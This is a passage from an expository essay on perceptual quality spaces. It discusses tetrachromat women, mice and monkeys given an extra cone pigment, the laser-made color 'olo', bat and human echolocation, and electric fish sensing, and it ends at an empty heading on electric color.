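The researchers then gave 15 painted discs to nine of the carriers, chosen because their sons had fairly good color discrimination, and to some of the sons. The discs came from two sets of paint mixtures, which the researchers calculated would overlap for normal vision but separate for a deuteranomalous man. Each person rated how different every pair looked on a scale from 0 to 10, and multidimensional scaling turned the ratings into a map. None of the 16 controls separated the two sets, but four carriers did, including cDa29. Her two deuteranomalous sons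 also separated them, while her son with normal vision did not.

The other three carriers who separated the discs made errors with the lights, so only cDa29 passed everything. Others in the group could have passed, because six of the 24 carriers never took the test with the flashes and 15 never rated the discs. Even so, the result is sometimes reported as one tetrachromat among 24 carriers.

Jordan and colleagues considered another explanation. If cDa29's retina consisted of large patches, some with normal cones and others with hybrid ones, she might use whichever patch worked best for each light without comparing all four signals at one place. When asked, she said the light did not look patchy. That answer and her fast responses make this explanation less likely but do not exclude it.

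### Why most carriers gain no dimension

Jordan and Mollon (2019), in *Tetrachromacy*, distinguish weak from strong tetrachromacy. In the weak form, the retina has four types of cone but passes on only three independent signals. In the strong form, all four signals reach the brain separately. Most carriers seem to have at most the weak form.

The signals of two cone types can merge before the brain compares them. If nerve cells always add the response of a hybrid cone to that of a normal L cone, later processing receives only the sum, which many different pairs of responses can produce. Konstantakopoulou, Rodriguez-Carmona and Barbur (2012) tested carriers' color sensitivity at different light levels, and suggest that hybrid cones tend to pool their signals with those of the most similar normal type.

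The two pigments may also be too alike to give a useful difference, though their separation alone does not seem to predict performance. By one estimate, cDa29's three longer-wavelength pigments peak at about 530, 545 and 557 nanometers, so the hybrid is well separated from both neighbors. But another carrier, cDa15, performed normally with 11 nanometers between her hybrid and L pigments, close to cDa29's 12. A third, cDa20, had only 4 and still separated the discs. The proportions of the cone types probably matter too, and the density of pigment in each cone may matter. In 2007, Wachtler and colleagues modeled how a brain could learn to separate the signals and concluded that natural scenes contain too little information for it to learn a fourth one unaided.

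Nobody has since found a group of women like cDa29. Kimberly Jameson and her colleagues have argued that tetrachromacy may be much more common, because the L pigment comes in two versions. In people of European descent, about 62% of the genes for this pigment are one version and 38% are the other, so the share of women in this group with both should be 1 − (0.62² + 0.38²), or 47%. In a 2001 study, 23 women with both versions marked an average of 10 bands of color in a projected spectrum, while other women marked an average of 7.6.

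Jordan and Mollon are unconvinced. The two versions differ by only 4 or 5 nanometers, and drawing lines across a spectrum can itself create new bands. Smeulders and colleagues found that people with normal vision went from seeing 7 bands to 25 or 30 as the number of lines increased. The number of bands also reflects how finely someone divides the colors they see, and finer division need not involve a new dimension.

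Jordan and Mollon estimate that about 3.9 million women in the United Kingdom have a hybrid gene, but only 48,585 have the 12-nanometer separation they consider best. That is about one in 80, which may explain why small studies find so few. They add that recruiting mothers through their color-blind sons is a poor way to find them. The best candidates may be relatives of men whose color deficiency is too slight for them to notice.

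Some animals have many more types of photoreceptor than either group of women. According to *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision*, mantis shrimps have up to 16 but do not rely on fine comparisons between them. They seem to recognize colors by scanning, which is quick but less precise. Counting receptor types can therefore overestimate the number of dimensions in an animal's color space, and Nagel's experiments with large patches suggest that it can also underestimate that number.

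For cDa29, the orange light differs from every mixture of red and green. It is unclear whether she experiences this as a new hue or as something like a finer shade of orange, because the published report includes only one question about appearance, the one about patches. Asking her might not settle it. Jordan and Mollon similarly argue that if a tetrachromatic painter faithfully painted what she sees, everyone else who looked at the picture would miss the extra differences.

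## Adding a color signal to an existing visual system

cDa29 has had four types of cone all her life, so she cannot compare her colors with the ones she would see with three. In other experiments, researchers added a color signal to a visual system that lacked it. The results bear on whether a brain can use such a signal, and on whether the colors a perceiver already saw stay the same.

### Mice with a human pigment

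Mice, like most mammals, have only two cone pigments. *Genetically engineered mice with an additional class of cone photoreceptors* (2003) describes how researchers replaced the mouse gene for the M pigment, which is on the X chromosome, with the human gene for the L pigment. Like a woman who carries a hybrid gene, a female mouse with one copy of each gene has a mixture of cones, some with the mouse pigment and some with the human one.

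UCSB's *Genetic Modification Enables Mice to See New Colors* (2007) describes how Gerald Jacobs, Jeremy Nathans and colleagues tested such females, choosing mice with roughly equal numbers of the two kinds of cone. Each mouse faced three lit panels and got a drop of soy milk for picking the one that differed from the other two. Over tens of thousands of trials, the engineered mice chose correctly 80% of the time, while normal mice did so a third of the time, the same as guessing.

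UCSB calls the improvement nearly instantaneous, meaning that the mouse brain did not first have to evolve new circuits. But individual mice needed thousands of training trials, according to Phillips in *New clues to why we see red*. Two females with both pigments still failed. Jacobs thought this might be because both had lopsided proportions of the two kinds of cone.

*Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images* points out that success on this test does not prove that the mice gained a chromatic dimension, and it makes the same point about the monkeys that researchers treated later. Suppose the mouse brain treats all M and L cones as one type. Red light would excite the cones with human pigment much more than their neighbors, while green light would excite both about equally. The red panel might look blotchy and the green one smooth, so the mouse could find the odd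 panel by its texture. However, the two kinds of cone are intermingled across the retina, which makes large blotches less likely.

### Monkeys treated as adults

Male squirrel monkeys have two types of cone. In *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates* (2009), Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues gave two color-blind adults the human gene for the L pigment. They injected a modified virus carrying the gene under the retina at three places in each eye. By their estimate, 15% to 36% of the M cones then made the L pigment as well as their own. These cones responded to longer wavelengths than untreated M cones, which gave the monkeys a third kind of cone signal.

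The monkeys had to touch a patch of colored dots among grey dots on a screen. The dots varied in size and brightness, so the monkeys could not find the patch by its brightness. The patch appeared in one of three positions. The threshold for a hue was the saturation at which a monkey found the patch 57% of the time. Testing all 16 hues took four to six months, and the monkeys completed the whole set three times before treatment. They easily found blues and yellows but always failed with a blue-green and a red-violet, and more than a year of practice did not help.

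About 20 weeks after the injections, when earlier work suggested that the new gene would be strongly active, both monkeys began to detect blue-green and red-violet. They needed these hues to be at least two and a half times as saturated as a female born with three cone types did, with thresholds averaging 0.08 on a standard color chart compared with less than 0.03 for her. The improvement had lasted more than two years when Mancuso and colleagues published. Three other monkeys had received a faulty version of the virus at about a sixteenth of the dose, and recordings from their eyes showed no reliable change. The one whose color vision was tested was no better a year later, so the injections alone do not explain the result.

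Mancuso and colleagues also tested whether the monkeys had merely exchanged one kind of dichromacy for another. With a single chromatic dimension, all hues lie on a line from blue through grey to yellow, so a series of wavelengths that starts at blue and ends at yellow must cross grey somewhere. With two, the series can go around grey. For a dichromat, the crossing is near 495 nanometers with only S and M cones, near 505 with only S and L cones, and in between for any mixture of M and L that the brain treats as one type. If the treatment had only moved the crossing, each monkey would have become able to tell one blue-green from grey but unable to tell another from grey. The researchers tested one monkey at 496 and 500 nanometers and the other at 496 and 507. The thresholds were similar to those at 490, so they had found no wavelength that still looked grey.

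The monkeys could also tell the blue-green from the red-violet, so the treatment had given them more than one new color that differed from grey. This is stronger evidence for a new dimension than the mouse experiment provides, though it comes from only two animals.

Many researchers had expected such a treatment to fail in adults, because animals that grow up with one eye covered never regain normal sight in it. The monkeys improved at about the time the pigment should have appeared, so Mancuso and colleagues infer that the monkeys' brains did not need rewiring. They suggest that the monkeys reused the circuits for blue and yellow, in which cells compare signals from S and M cones. After treatment, some of these cells would compare S cones with ordinary M cones and others with treated ones, and any difference between the two groups' responses would carry the new color information. They add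 that nobody can know whether the monkeys have new sensations of red and green.

### People born without working cones

People with *achromatopsia*, an inherited disease, have no working cones. They see poorly in daylight and cannot tell colors apart. Most cases come from faults in either of two genes, CNGA3 and CNGB3, that cones need to respond to light. Researchers have used modified viruses to deliver working copies of these genes.

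| Faulty gene | People treated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CNGB3 | 23 (11 adults and 12 children) | Color vision improved in 6; no consistent pattern across measures |
| CNGA3 | 9, in one eye | Sharper vision and better contrast sensitivity for at least three years |

The CNGB3 figures come from *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia* and the three-year result from *Biology, Pathobiology and Gene Therapy of CNG Channel-Related Retinopathies*. In the CNGB3 trial, 21 of the 23 participants gave better answers on questionnaires about vision and quality of life, so many people who felt they had benefited did not improve on color. *AAV for Gene Therapy in Ocular Diseases* reports that color perception also improved in the treated eyes of the CNGA3 patients. That trial was small and, according to *Safety and Vision Outcomes of Subretinal Gene Therapy Targeting Cone Photoreceptors*, nonrandomized. Two further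 trials, one for each gene, produced no clinically meaningful gain in sharpness of vision or relief from sensitivity to light, according to *Current clinical applications of AAV-mediated gene therapy*.

These patients could in principle answer the question the monkeys cannot, because they can describe what they see. But the therapy tries to restore every type of cone at once, and it can also change sharpness, contrast and comfort in bright light. A small improvement on a color test does not show how many chromatic dimensions a patient has gained. People with red-green color blindness would be closer to the monkeys, since they lack one type of cone but otherwise see normally. However, *Dyschromatopsia* reports that they have no effective treatment yet.

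### A color beyond the natural range

A perceiver can also gain new colors without gaining a dimension. Any natural light that excites M cones also excites some S or L cones, because the cones' sensitivities overlap. Natural light therefore reaches only part of the triangle of relative cone signals and never comes near the M corner.

Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, tried to stimulate only M cones by aiming laser light at individual cones. In each of five subjects, they mapped the type of every one of the 1,000 to 2,000 cones in a small patch of retina. They tracked the eye with infrared light and delivered about 100,000 tiny pulses of visible light per second, adjusting the aim as the eye moved. Subjects looked at a fixed point and saw a colored square, about one degree wide, four degrees to the side. The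 researchers named the color of pure M stimulation "olo".

The light reached L and S cones as well as the targeted M cones. In the model that best fits the data, the targeted cones captured only a third of the light and neighboring cones captured the rest. One subject's cones were 60% L, 32% M and 8% S. If the stray light was divided in those proportions, the M cones received 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.32), or about 55% of the light, and the L cones about 40%. Even so, the color was outside the natural range.

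In a color-matching test, the olo square alternated with an adjustable square in the same place, so subjects saw both with the same cones. The adjustable square could show light of nearly a single wavelength, the most saturated light in nature. No wavelength was saturated enough to match olo, so every subject had to add white light to the olo square, which then matched a wavelength between 501 and 512 nanometers.

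Suppose, for illustration, that the single wavelength produces L, M and S signals of 40, 50 and 10, and the added white contributes 5 to each. Since olo plus white equals the single wavelength, subtracting the white gives olo signals of 35, 45 and 5. The M cones' share of the total is 53% for olo and 50% for the single wavelength. The single wavelength is already at the edge of what natural light can produce, and olo lies beyond that edge.

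Subjects called olo "teal", "green" or "blue-greenish". They rated its saturation 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the matching wavelengths. When the researchers deliberately aimed each pulse two cones off target, the square's color shifted back toward the laser's ordinary color. Three of the five subjects were coauthors who knew the purpose of the study, though not which condition they were seeing on each trial. Their expectations could more easily account for the ratings than for the need to add white.

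Olo still consists of three cone signals, so it adds no dimension to human color space. It lies a little beyond vivid teal, in the direction that runs from grey through pale teal. In Rosenthal's terms, the laser adds a few just-noticeable differences at one edge of the space. The treated monkeys, by contrast, gained red-violet and blue-green, which lie off the line that had contained all their colors.

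### Whether the old colors change

The monkeys could see yellow before treatment, but whether yellow is the same quality for them afterwards depends on how much of a quality space is needed to determine one quality. Fleming and Shea contrast two views. On the *instantiated-relations view*, people experience relations only among the qualities present in their experience. When they see red beside orange, they experience the two as close, but when they see red alone, they don't experience its distance from green. Fleming and Shea compare a single experience to the level of mercury in a thermometer, which represents one temperature without representing its relations to others. On the *whole-structure view*, the shape of the entire space affects what each experience is like, even when no other quality is present. They compare this to the blue dot on a phone's map, which represents where the user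 is relative to everywhere else on the map. On this view, a creature that could only ever experience one flash of light would not experience it as having any particular color.

On Rosenthal's view, immediate neighbors fix a quality, so adding a dimension to the space must change every existing color, because each one gains new neighbors. A treated monkey's yellow, for example, gains the slightly redder and slightly greener neighbors that a dichromat's yellow lacks. Olo gives a new neighbor only to the most saturated teals, so it seems to leave the other colors unchanged.

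| View | A treated monkey's yellow | A person's red after seeing olo |
|---|---|---|
| Whole structure | Changes | Changes, if olo is new to the space |
| Instantiated relations | Stays the same when seen alone | Stays the same when seen alone |
| Rosenthal's neighbors | Changes, because it gains neighbors | Stays the same |

Fleming and Shea define the whole structure by the experiences that could occur, so whether olo changes it depends on whether people could already have experienced olo. The people who saw olo had ordinary eyes and brains, so arguably they always could have and lacked only the right laser. On that reading, the laser gave them access to a part of their space that was already there, and red doesn't change. The monkeys' case is less clear. If their old blue-yellow circuits carry the new signal, their brains may also have been capable of the new states before they had the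 pigment.

Rosenthal's best reply is to accept that yellow changes and deny that this is a problem. He already accepts that the qualities an individual has can change, and that qualities can differ in precision. A shade seen out of the corner of the eye, for example, occupies a larger region of the space than the same shade seen directly. The monkey's old yellow would then be an imprecise quality covering what are now several colors, from orange to yellow-green, and its new yellow would be more precise. Since he thinks that how a color appears is less fine-grained than its perceptual role, the new yellow could still look much as the old one did.

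This reply works better for yellow than for grey. Before treatment, a monkey had one quality for grey, the blue-green and the red-violet. Afterwards it has three. If the three colors look as different to the monkey as they do to people, at most one can still look the way it did before. Rosenthal's account doesn't determine which one. He could answer that none of them does, and that gaining a whole dimension should change how things look.

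Even if the treated monkeys could describe what they see, their reports would not settle which view is right. The treated cones absorb more long-wavelength light than before, so the brain now receives a different signal from yellow light, and yellow might look different for that reason alone. Fleming and Shea therefore say that a proper test has to change the structure of the space and then recreate exactly the same local pattern of brain activity. If the experience differs, the structure itself makes a difference. They cite an experiment by Song and colleagues in which training meant to strengthen the connections between two points in the visual field also altered the perceived distance between untrained points. But the training may have changed the activity that the untrained points produce, and a proper test has to rule that out.

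Fong and colleagues propose using a laser to stimulate some of a person's cones as if they contained a different pigment, which might give a color-blind person three color signals or a person with normal vision four. If the brain learned to use the extra signal, the experimenter could deliver the original signals to the same cones and ask the person whether yellow still looked the same. But the person would be comparing it with a memory from before the training, and that memory might have changed.

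## Bats and the dimensions of echolocation

Gene therapy and the laser changed color vision, which most people have. A bat can catch a moth in complete darkness by calling and listening for the echoes, and most people would say they have no sense like that. Researchers can still measure JNDs for this sense, as they do for color, by training bats to choose between echoes.

### What an echo contains

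Many of the experiments used the big brown bat (*Eptesicus fuscus*), which eats insects. Its calls usually last a few milliseconds and sweep from about 100 kilohertz down to 20, almost entirely too high for people to hear.

Sound travels through air at about 343 meters per second and has to go out and back, so an object at a distance of d meters returns an echo after

t = 2d / 343 seconds

An echo from an object 1 meter away returns 5.8 milliseconds after the bat's call. Moving the object by 1 centimeter changes this delay by 58 microseconds (millionths of a second, or µs).

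The bat's ear divides a call into many narrow frequency bands. *Reflections on the neural processing of echoes for distance information in echolocating bats* (Grinnell, 2026) cites an estimate of 50 to 100 bands for the big brown bat. In the standard model, the bat measures the time between call and echo separately in each band and combines the results. Wider sweeps should then give more accurate distances, and the evidence supports this. Big brown bats judged distance less well when researchers filtered some frequencies out of the echoes. Among five related European species, those with wider sweeps could catch prey closer to a wall, despite the wall's interfering echoes.

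To find an object's direction, the bat compares the arrival time, loudness and frequencies of the echo at its two ears. It can get its speed relative to the object from how the echo's delay changes from one call to the next. If a bat flies toward a wall at 5 meters per second and calls every tenth of a second, each echo's delay is 2.9 milliseconds shorter than the last. Flying toward the wall also raises the pitch of the echo (the Doppler effect). At that speed, a 60-kilohertz note returns at about 61.8 kilohertz, a change that is useful to bats whose calls include a long steady note.

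Size is harder to judge, because a large object far away can return as loud an echo as a small one nearby. The bat could use the range of directions the echoes come from, but it would have to take distance into account. An object whose echoes span 10 degrees is about 17 centimeters wide at 1 meter and 35 centimeters wide at 2 meters.

Shape and texture depend on depth. A moth's head, wings and abdomen reflect sound from slightly different distances. James Simmons's *Acoustic-Imaging Computations by Echolocating Bats* reports that the big brown bat's ear merges echoes that arrive within about 350 µs of each other, which corresponds to 6 centimeters of depth. The bat therefore cannot time the echoes from a moth's parts separately. But two merged reflections cancel at frequencies where one lags the other by half a wave cycle, one and a half cycles, and so on. If the lag is τ, the frequencies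 missing from the echo are 1/(2τ), 3/(2τ), 5/(2τ) and so on.

| Depth between two equal reflecting points | Lag | Missing frequencies between 20 and 100 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 12 µs | 43 |
| 5 mm | 29 µs | 51, 86 |
| 1 cm | 58 µs | 26, 43, 60, 77, 94 |

The closer together the missing frequencies are, the greater the depth. A rough surface has many small reflecting points at different depths, so its echo has a more complicated pattern.

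### How small a difference a bat can detect

In the usual test of distance, a bat faces two targets and gets food for choosing the nearer one. Finneran, Jones and colleagues (2018) summarize the results in *Jittered echo-delay resolution in bottlenose dolphins (Tursiops truncatus)*. Six species of bat chose correctly 75% of the time when the distances differed by 1 to 2 centimeters, or about 60 to 120 µs of delay. The greater horseshoe bat needed a difference of 3 to 4 centimeters. Tests that played the bat's own calls back through a loudspeaker after a set delay gave similar thresholds, but Heinrich and Wiegrebe, in *Size Constancy in Bat Biosonar?*, found that three pale spear-nosed bats needed an average difference of 4.2 centimeters at a distance of about 2 meters.

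These figures probably understate the bats' precision, because the bats move their heads as they scan from one target to the other. Simmons and his colleagues estimated that, without the error from these movements, the big brown bat's threshold would fall from about 1.3 centimeters to between 0.5 and 0.7. Thresholds may also grow with distance. Dolphins echolocate too, and one needed a difference of 0.9 centimeters at 1 meter and 3 centimeters at 7 meters.

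Bats' sensitivity to changes in echo delay also depends on how fast the delay shifts back and forth. *Flutter sensitivity in FM bats. Part I* reports that pale spear-nosed bats detected shifts of 66 to 194 µs at rates below 20 cycles per second or above 50. They needed shifts of about 1,340 µs at 20 cycles per second and about 760 µs at 50.

A *jitter* test avoids most of the error from head movements. Echoes from one side of the bat always return after the same delay, while echoes from the other side alternate between two delays. The bat gets food for choosing the alternating side. Simmons reported that three big brown bats chose correctly 75% of the time when the two delays differed by 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), roughly 1/100,000 of the duration of a nerve impulse. This difference corresponds to a change in distance of 1.7 thousandths of a millimeter.

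His bats also made more mistakes when the jitter was near 35 µs, which is about one wave cycle of their calls. If you slide a copy of the call along its echo, the two match best at the true delay, but they also match fairly well about one cycle away from it. Simmons concluded that the bat's brain does something equivalent to this comparison, which would require it to preserve the fine detail of the sound wave.

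Other laboratories confirmed that bats can detect jitter of less than 1 µs, but they did not find the extra mistakes near 35 µs or test jitters as small as 10 nanoseconds. Critics have proposed other cues the bats might have used. Pollak suggested that overlap between the calls, the echoes and stray sounds changed the frequencies the bats heard. Beedholm and Møhl, in *Bat sonar*, suggested that an electrical mismatch in the delay equipment slightly distorted the signal, and reported that a person could detect the effects of such a mismatch in a model experiment. In either case, a bat might have noticed a difference in sound without timing anything to 10 nanoseconds.

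Simmons and his colleagues have replied to both objections and maintain that an ideal receiver could reach this accuracy with the same echoes. That would mean the echoes carried enough information, but not that the bats used it. Simmons, Warnecke and Simmons (2024), in *Microseconds-level coding of echo delay in the auditory brainstem*, give the big brown bat's acuity as 1 µs or less and describe the mechanism as unresolved. Sub-microsecond timing has been found in other animals. *Neural timing of stimulus events with microsecond precision* reports that some electric fish detect time differences of 0.4 to 1 µs. The evidence for the 10-nanosecond figure is much weaker.

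Bats can also distinguish shapes and textures. In *Discrimination of object information by bat echolocation deciphered from acoustic simulations*, researchers trained five *Pipistrellus abramus* bats to approach one target and then offered it beside others. The three bats tested on shape always distinguished the target from one with its back half removed. All five were tested on a target with the same shape but a different texture, and they averaged 68% correct, with two reaching 93% and 80%. Each bat had only 15 trials, but a guessing bat would get 14 or more right in only about one in 2,000 such tests, so at least one of the bats could tell the textures apart.

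### The space these thresholds would give

Grinnell puts the working distance of echolocation at about 5 meters for many species. The table shows how many JNDs would fit in this distance if the threshold were constant, though the dolphin's results suggest that it varies over the distance.

| Threshold | Difference in distance | Steps in 5 meters |
|---|---|---|
| 247 µs (pale spear-nosed bats, two targets) | 4.2 cm | About 120 |
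| 60 µs (best of the six species, two targets) | 1 cm | About 490 |
| 1 µs (jitter) | 0.17 mm | About 29,000 |
| 10 ns (jitter, disputed) | 0.0017 mm | About 2.9 million |

Rosenthal accepts success in any task, so he would have to use the jitter thresholds. The dispute over 10 nanoseconds then affects how finely the bat's range dimension divides, by a factor of about a hundred, but not how many dimensions there are.

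Nobody knows how many dimensions a bat's echolocation space has. Direction would supply two and distance a third, and speed, loudness, size and texture might add more. For color, the number of receptor types sets a limit of three or four. The corresponding limit for echolocation is not much help, because a bat has 50 to 100 frequency bands in each ear and also hears the sound change over time. Far fewer values may be enough to represent an echo. *Efficient encoding of spectrotemporal information for bat echolocation* describes a simulation of the distance tests in which only 25 filters encode each echo.

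The bat also does not perceive the physical properties of an echo separately. A weaker sound makes its auditory neurons respond later, by about 15 µs for each decibel. *Three Sonars in One Bat* (Simmons, Bates and colleagues, 2009) reports that the bat perceives a weaker echo as a later one. An echo 10 decibels weaker should therefore seem to come from about 2.6 centimeters farther away. An object 2.6 centimeters farther away that reflected 10 decibels more sound should seem to be at the same distance as the nearer object. If the bat does not also perceive loudness, the two objects could be metamers for its sonar, like two lights that look the same to a bee.

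Simmons argues that bats perceive range and shape along the same dimension. In one experiment, he played echoes made of two copies of the call, 10 µs apart. The bats' ears should have merged the copies, but their mistakes in the jitter test followed the pattern he expected if they perceived two reflecting points at slightly different distances. When a change in loudness shifted the perceived distance of the first point, the second moved with it. He concludes that the bat works out the spacing of the points from the frequencies missing from the merged echo, then adds it to the distance of the nearer point.

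If he is right, a moth occupies several places at once on the range dimension, as a chord does on the scale of pitch. Some of what people would call texture might then be fine differences in distance rather than a separate quality. But the evidence comes from one species, largely from one laboratory, and concerns targets with two reflecting points. The *Pipistrellus* experiment does not settle whether bats perceive a rough surface as a set of distances or as something more like a tone of voice. An experimenter could train bats on one target and let them choose among others that differed in both distance and texture, much as Backhaus and colleagues did with bees and colors. The result might show whether the two vary independently for the bat.

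It is equally unclear whether a bat perceives delay as distance or as a property of sound. A bat that chooses the nearer target might perceive its distance, or might only have learned which sound leads to food. In his commentary *What do echolocating bats perceive?* (2024), Simmons doubts that the bat's brain converts calls and echoes entirely into a spatial display, like the picture engineers usually make from sonar signals for a human operator. He thinks the brain keeps the timing of the neurons' responses, and that this timing directly affects what the bat perceives.

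The bat may still perceive more than sounds. In a 2018 talk, *Now What is it like to be a bat?*, Simmons described the bat's percepts as sharply located in space even though the activity behind them is spread across the brain and over time. On his view, then, the bat perceives objects at distances by means of an auditory code. One could test whether it perceives distance by training it in the dark to choose the nearer of two targets and then letting it choose by sight alone. If it chose the nearer one without further training, that would be some evidence that it had learned about distance and not just about a sound.

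### People who echolocate

Some blind people find their way by tapping a cane or clicking with their mouths and listening to the echoes. Daniel Kish, who teaches blind people to get around, has written about using echoes as a child to ride a bicycle and climb trees. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Thomas Nagel claimed that bat sonar is unlike any sense we possess, though he mentioned blind people's echolocation in a footnote. In *Human Echolocation*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Michael Gordon dispute Nagel's claim, arguing that sighted people echolocate too, usually without noticing.

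There is good evidence that people can detect obstacles by sound. In 1944 Supa and colleagues asked blind and blindfolded sighted people to walk toward a large board and stop just before touching it. The blind participants detected it from several feet away and could stop within a few inches. The sighted participants did about as well after about thirty trials. Performance got steadily worse when the experimenters had people walk in socks, then plugged their ears, and finally played noise into their ears. With the noise, everyone walked into the board on every trial.

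Sighted people can also judge other properties of silent objects by ear. Rosenblum and colleagues found that people could estimate the distance to a wall 3 to 12 feet away. In an experiment by Rosenblum and Robart, blindfolded people distinguished a triangle, a square and a circle better than chance when loudspeakers behind the shapes played noise. The noise was almost equally loud at the listener's head for all three shapes, so people must have used something other than overall loudness.

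Many people who echolocate are wrong about how they do it. Blind people commonly thought they felt nearby objects as pressure on the face, and researchers called the ability "facial vision". One of Supa's blind participants believed sound only distracted him, until a long series of experiments and several collisions convinced him otherwise. Participants detected objects well with cloth over their faces, but badly when only their ears were blocked.

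Schwitzgebel and Gordon go further and claim that people constantly have auditory experiences of silent objects, such as a wall or a desk, and fail to recognize them. For example, when a musicians' practice room imitates the acoustics of a much larger room, people typically look up as they enter, as if to check the height of the ceiling. Schwitzgebel and Gordon also note that people who speak with their eyes closed while a friend moves a hand in front of their face can usually hear roughly where the hand is, and are often surprised that they can.

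One objection is that people hear only their own voice change and infer that something is there. Schwitzgebel and his coauthor reply that the line between objects that make sound and objects that modify it is too blurred to mark the limits of what people hear. A metal bookcase, for example, rings when someone claps nearby. Another objection is that learning about echolocation creates the experience. They find this unlikely, because people who change their minds say that they had been mistaken, not that their hearing has changed. The case that people can echolocate does not depend on these replies, which rest on introspection. The chapter argues that introspection is unreliable, and Schwitzgebel admits at the end that he is not sure he hears the wall beside him.

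On Rosenthal's account, a sighted person who can discriminate silent objects by their echoes already has a small, coarse quality space for echolocation, even if they haven't noticed it. The physical signal is also much the same as the bat's. For both, a wall 3 feet away returns an echo after about 5.3 milliseconds. But the bat's quality space is far finer, and bats use frequencies that people cannot hear.

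Allen-Hermanson argues in *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness* that echolocation is simply a form of hearing, so the experiences of expert human echolocators may give us some idea of the bat's. But human echolocators describe the experience differently. Some still report pressure on the face after they learn that they are using sound. Eight blind people whom Kells interviewed in 2001 described a sense that something was present or that a space was open, rather than sound or pressure. Since people do not all describe echolocation as hearing, the fact that bats use their ears is weak evidence that it seems like hearing to them.

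### Whether a bat has a point of view

All of this assumes that a bat perceives objects. In *What Is It Like to Be Boring and Myopic?* (1993), the philosopher Kathleen Akins questioned that assumption. Richard Dawkins had suggested that a bat's sonar gives it something like our visual picture of a three-dimensional world. Akins thought the neuroscience pointed to something much simpler.

She imagined a tiny pilot inside the bat, reading dials that show a target's distance, direction and suitability as food. The dials correspond to areas of the bat's auditory cortex that process this information. She then argued that the pilot is unnecessary, because a fairly simple system could connect the dials directly to the wings. For example, a fixed rule could make the bat turn sharply upward when a large object looms ahead.

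Akins gave several reasons to think that bats work this way. A hunting bat follows a fixed routine of searching, approaching and attacking. Many of its auditory neurons respond only to one narrow feature of an echo. The bat also seems to drop information as soon as it no longer needs it, so in the final attack it knows little except the target's precise distance. She assumed that to have a point of view, a creature must distinguish itself from the world and recognize a particular object when it encounters it again. If the bat represents no objects, there is nothing for it to perceive in a batlike way, and there may be nothing it is like to be a bat.

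Allen-Hermanson accepts Akins's standard for a point of view, at least for the sake of argument, and replies that bats meet it. Narrowly tuned neurons don't rule this out, since human vision also starts from cells that respond only to edges or orientations, and later processing combines their signals. Bats also seem to remember their targets. If a moth dodges at the last moment, the bat continues the attack or goes back to the approach, as Akins herself noted, instead of starting its search again.

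Bats also use echoes for more than hunting. They can distinguish trees with needles from trees with broad leaves. In one experiment, bats changed their flight and calls when researchers put an obstacle in a familiar corridor, and gradually stopped reacting as they got used to it. Simmons, Bates and colleagues flew big brown bats through rows of hanging chains, where echoes from one call were still arriving when the bat made the next. The bats shifted the frequencies of the two calls apart by up to 8 kilohertz, which would help them tell which echoes belonged to which call. They stopped shifting the frequencies when the echoes no longer overlapped.

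Another reply to Akins is that bats that echolocate can also see, whereas her evidence was almost all about sonar. Little brown bats, the species she discussed, avoided strings 2 millimeters thick by sight in dim light when their ears were partly blocked. Field studies suggest that some bats use trees and fences as landmarks. A bat might therefore perceive objects by sight even if it perceived none by sonar.

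These replies seriously weaken the idea that a bat is a bundle of simple reflexes. They don't show that bats are conscious, because a robot can also remember a target and follow a map. But the reflex view wouldn't have shown that bats aren't conscious either, since, as Griffin pointed out, a sneeze is a reflex and people feel it. Akins was more cautious than some who cite her, and concluded that she could take no stand on whether there is anything it is like to be a bat.

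Her argument raises a separate problem for a quality space, whether or not the bat is conscious. Suppose one system uses distance to time the attack, another uses the flutter of an insect's wings to choose prey, and no part of the brain combines the two. The bat would have two small orderings of qualities, and there would be no fact about how similar a near, smooth target is to a distant, fluttering one for the bat. Simmons's evidence that bats place distance and shape on a single scale counts against such a complete separation, at least for those two properties.

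## Electric and magnetic senses and what makes a sense distinct

Bats detect echoes with their ears, so echolocation may be a form of hearing. Some fish sense electric fields through organs that people lack, and some birds navigate by the earth's magnetic field using an organ that nobody has identified for certain. Quality-space theory has to sort these animals' qualities into senses before it can place them, because each quality space belongs to one sense. For example, orange lies between red and yellow, but no quality lies between red and the smell of vinegar. People seem to know which of their own qualities belong together from what seeing and smelling are like. Nobody knows what an electric sense is like, or whether it is like anything, but a theory that defines qualities by discrimination should be able to sort qualities into senses without that knowledge.

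### Electric images and distance

Two groups of fish, one in Africa and one in Central and South America, independently evolved the ability to find objects by generating weak electric fields. Most experiments on object recognition in these fish used an African species, *Gnathonemus petersii*, the elephantnose fish, which hunts at night for small animals buried in the beds of muddy rivers. *Mormyrid fish as models for investigating sensory‐motor integration* (Skeels, von der Emde and Burt de Perera, 2023) describes how its electric sense works.

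The fish has an organ of modified muscle cells near its tail that fires short pulses with much longer silences between them. Each pulse creates an electric field in the surrounding water. An object that conducts better than water, such as a worm, draws current toward itself, so the pulse is stronger at the skin facing it. A stone has the opposite effect. The object's *electric image* is the area of skin where the voltage changes. A metal object's image has a center where the pulse is stronger, surrounded by a ring where it is weaker. Plastic produces the opposite pattern. Receptors in the skin detect these changes. They are densest on the head and on a movable appendage on the chin, and the tail has none. The fish also distorts the field when it bends, but its brain cancels these effects using a copy of the command that fires the organ.

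The fish has no lens to focus the electric image, so the image is always blurred, and the sense works only up to about one body length away. A distant object's image has gentler edges than a near one's, so the fish can judge distance by comparing how steeply the voltage changes across the skin with how much it changes at the peak. The numbers in the table are for illustration.

| Object | Change at the peak | Steepest slope | Slope divided by peak |
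|---|---|---|---|
| Small and near | 4% | 2% per cm | 0.5 per cm |
| Large and near | 10% | 5% per cm | 0.5 per cm |
| Large and far | 4% | 1% per cm | 0.25 per cm |

The ratio of the electric image's slope to its peak lets the fish tell a small near object from a large far one, which the peak alone would not. For most objects, this ratio depends only on distance, as long as the fish uses the slope on the head side of the image. A swimming fish can get a similar ratio from a single receptor by tracking how the voltage there changes as it passes the object.

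The fish make mistakes that we would expect if this account is right. In *Distance discrimination during active electrolocation*, Schwarz and von der Emde trained them to choose between objects at different distances. The fish consistently judged hollow, water-filled cubes and spheres to be farther away than they were, but these errors disappeared with more training. As with the trained bees, it is unclear whether the training changed what the fish perceived or only how they chose.

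### Electric color

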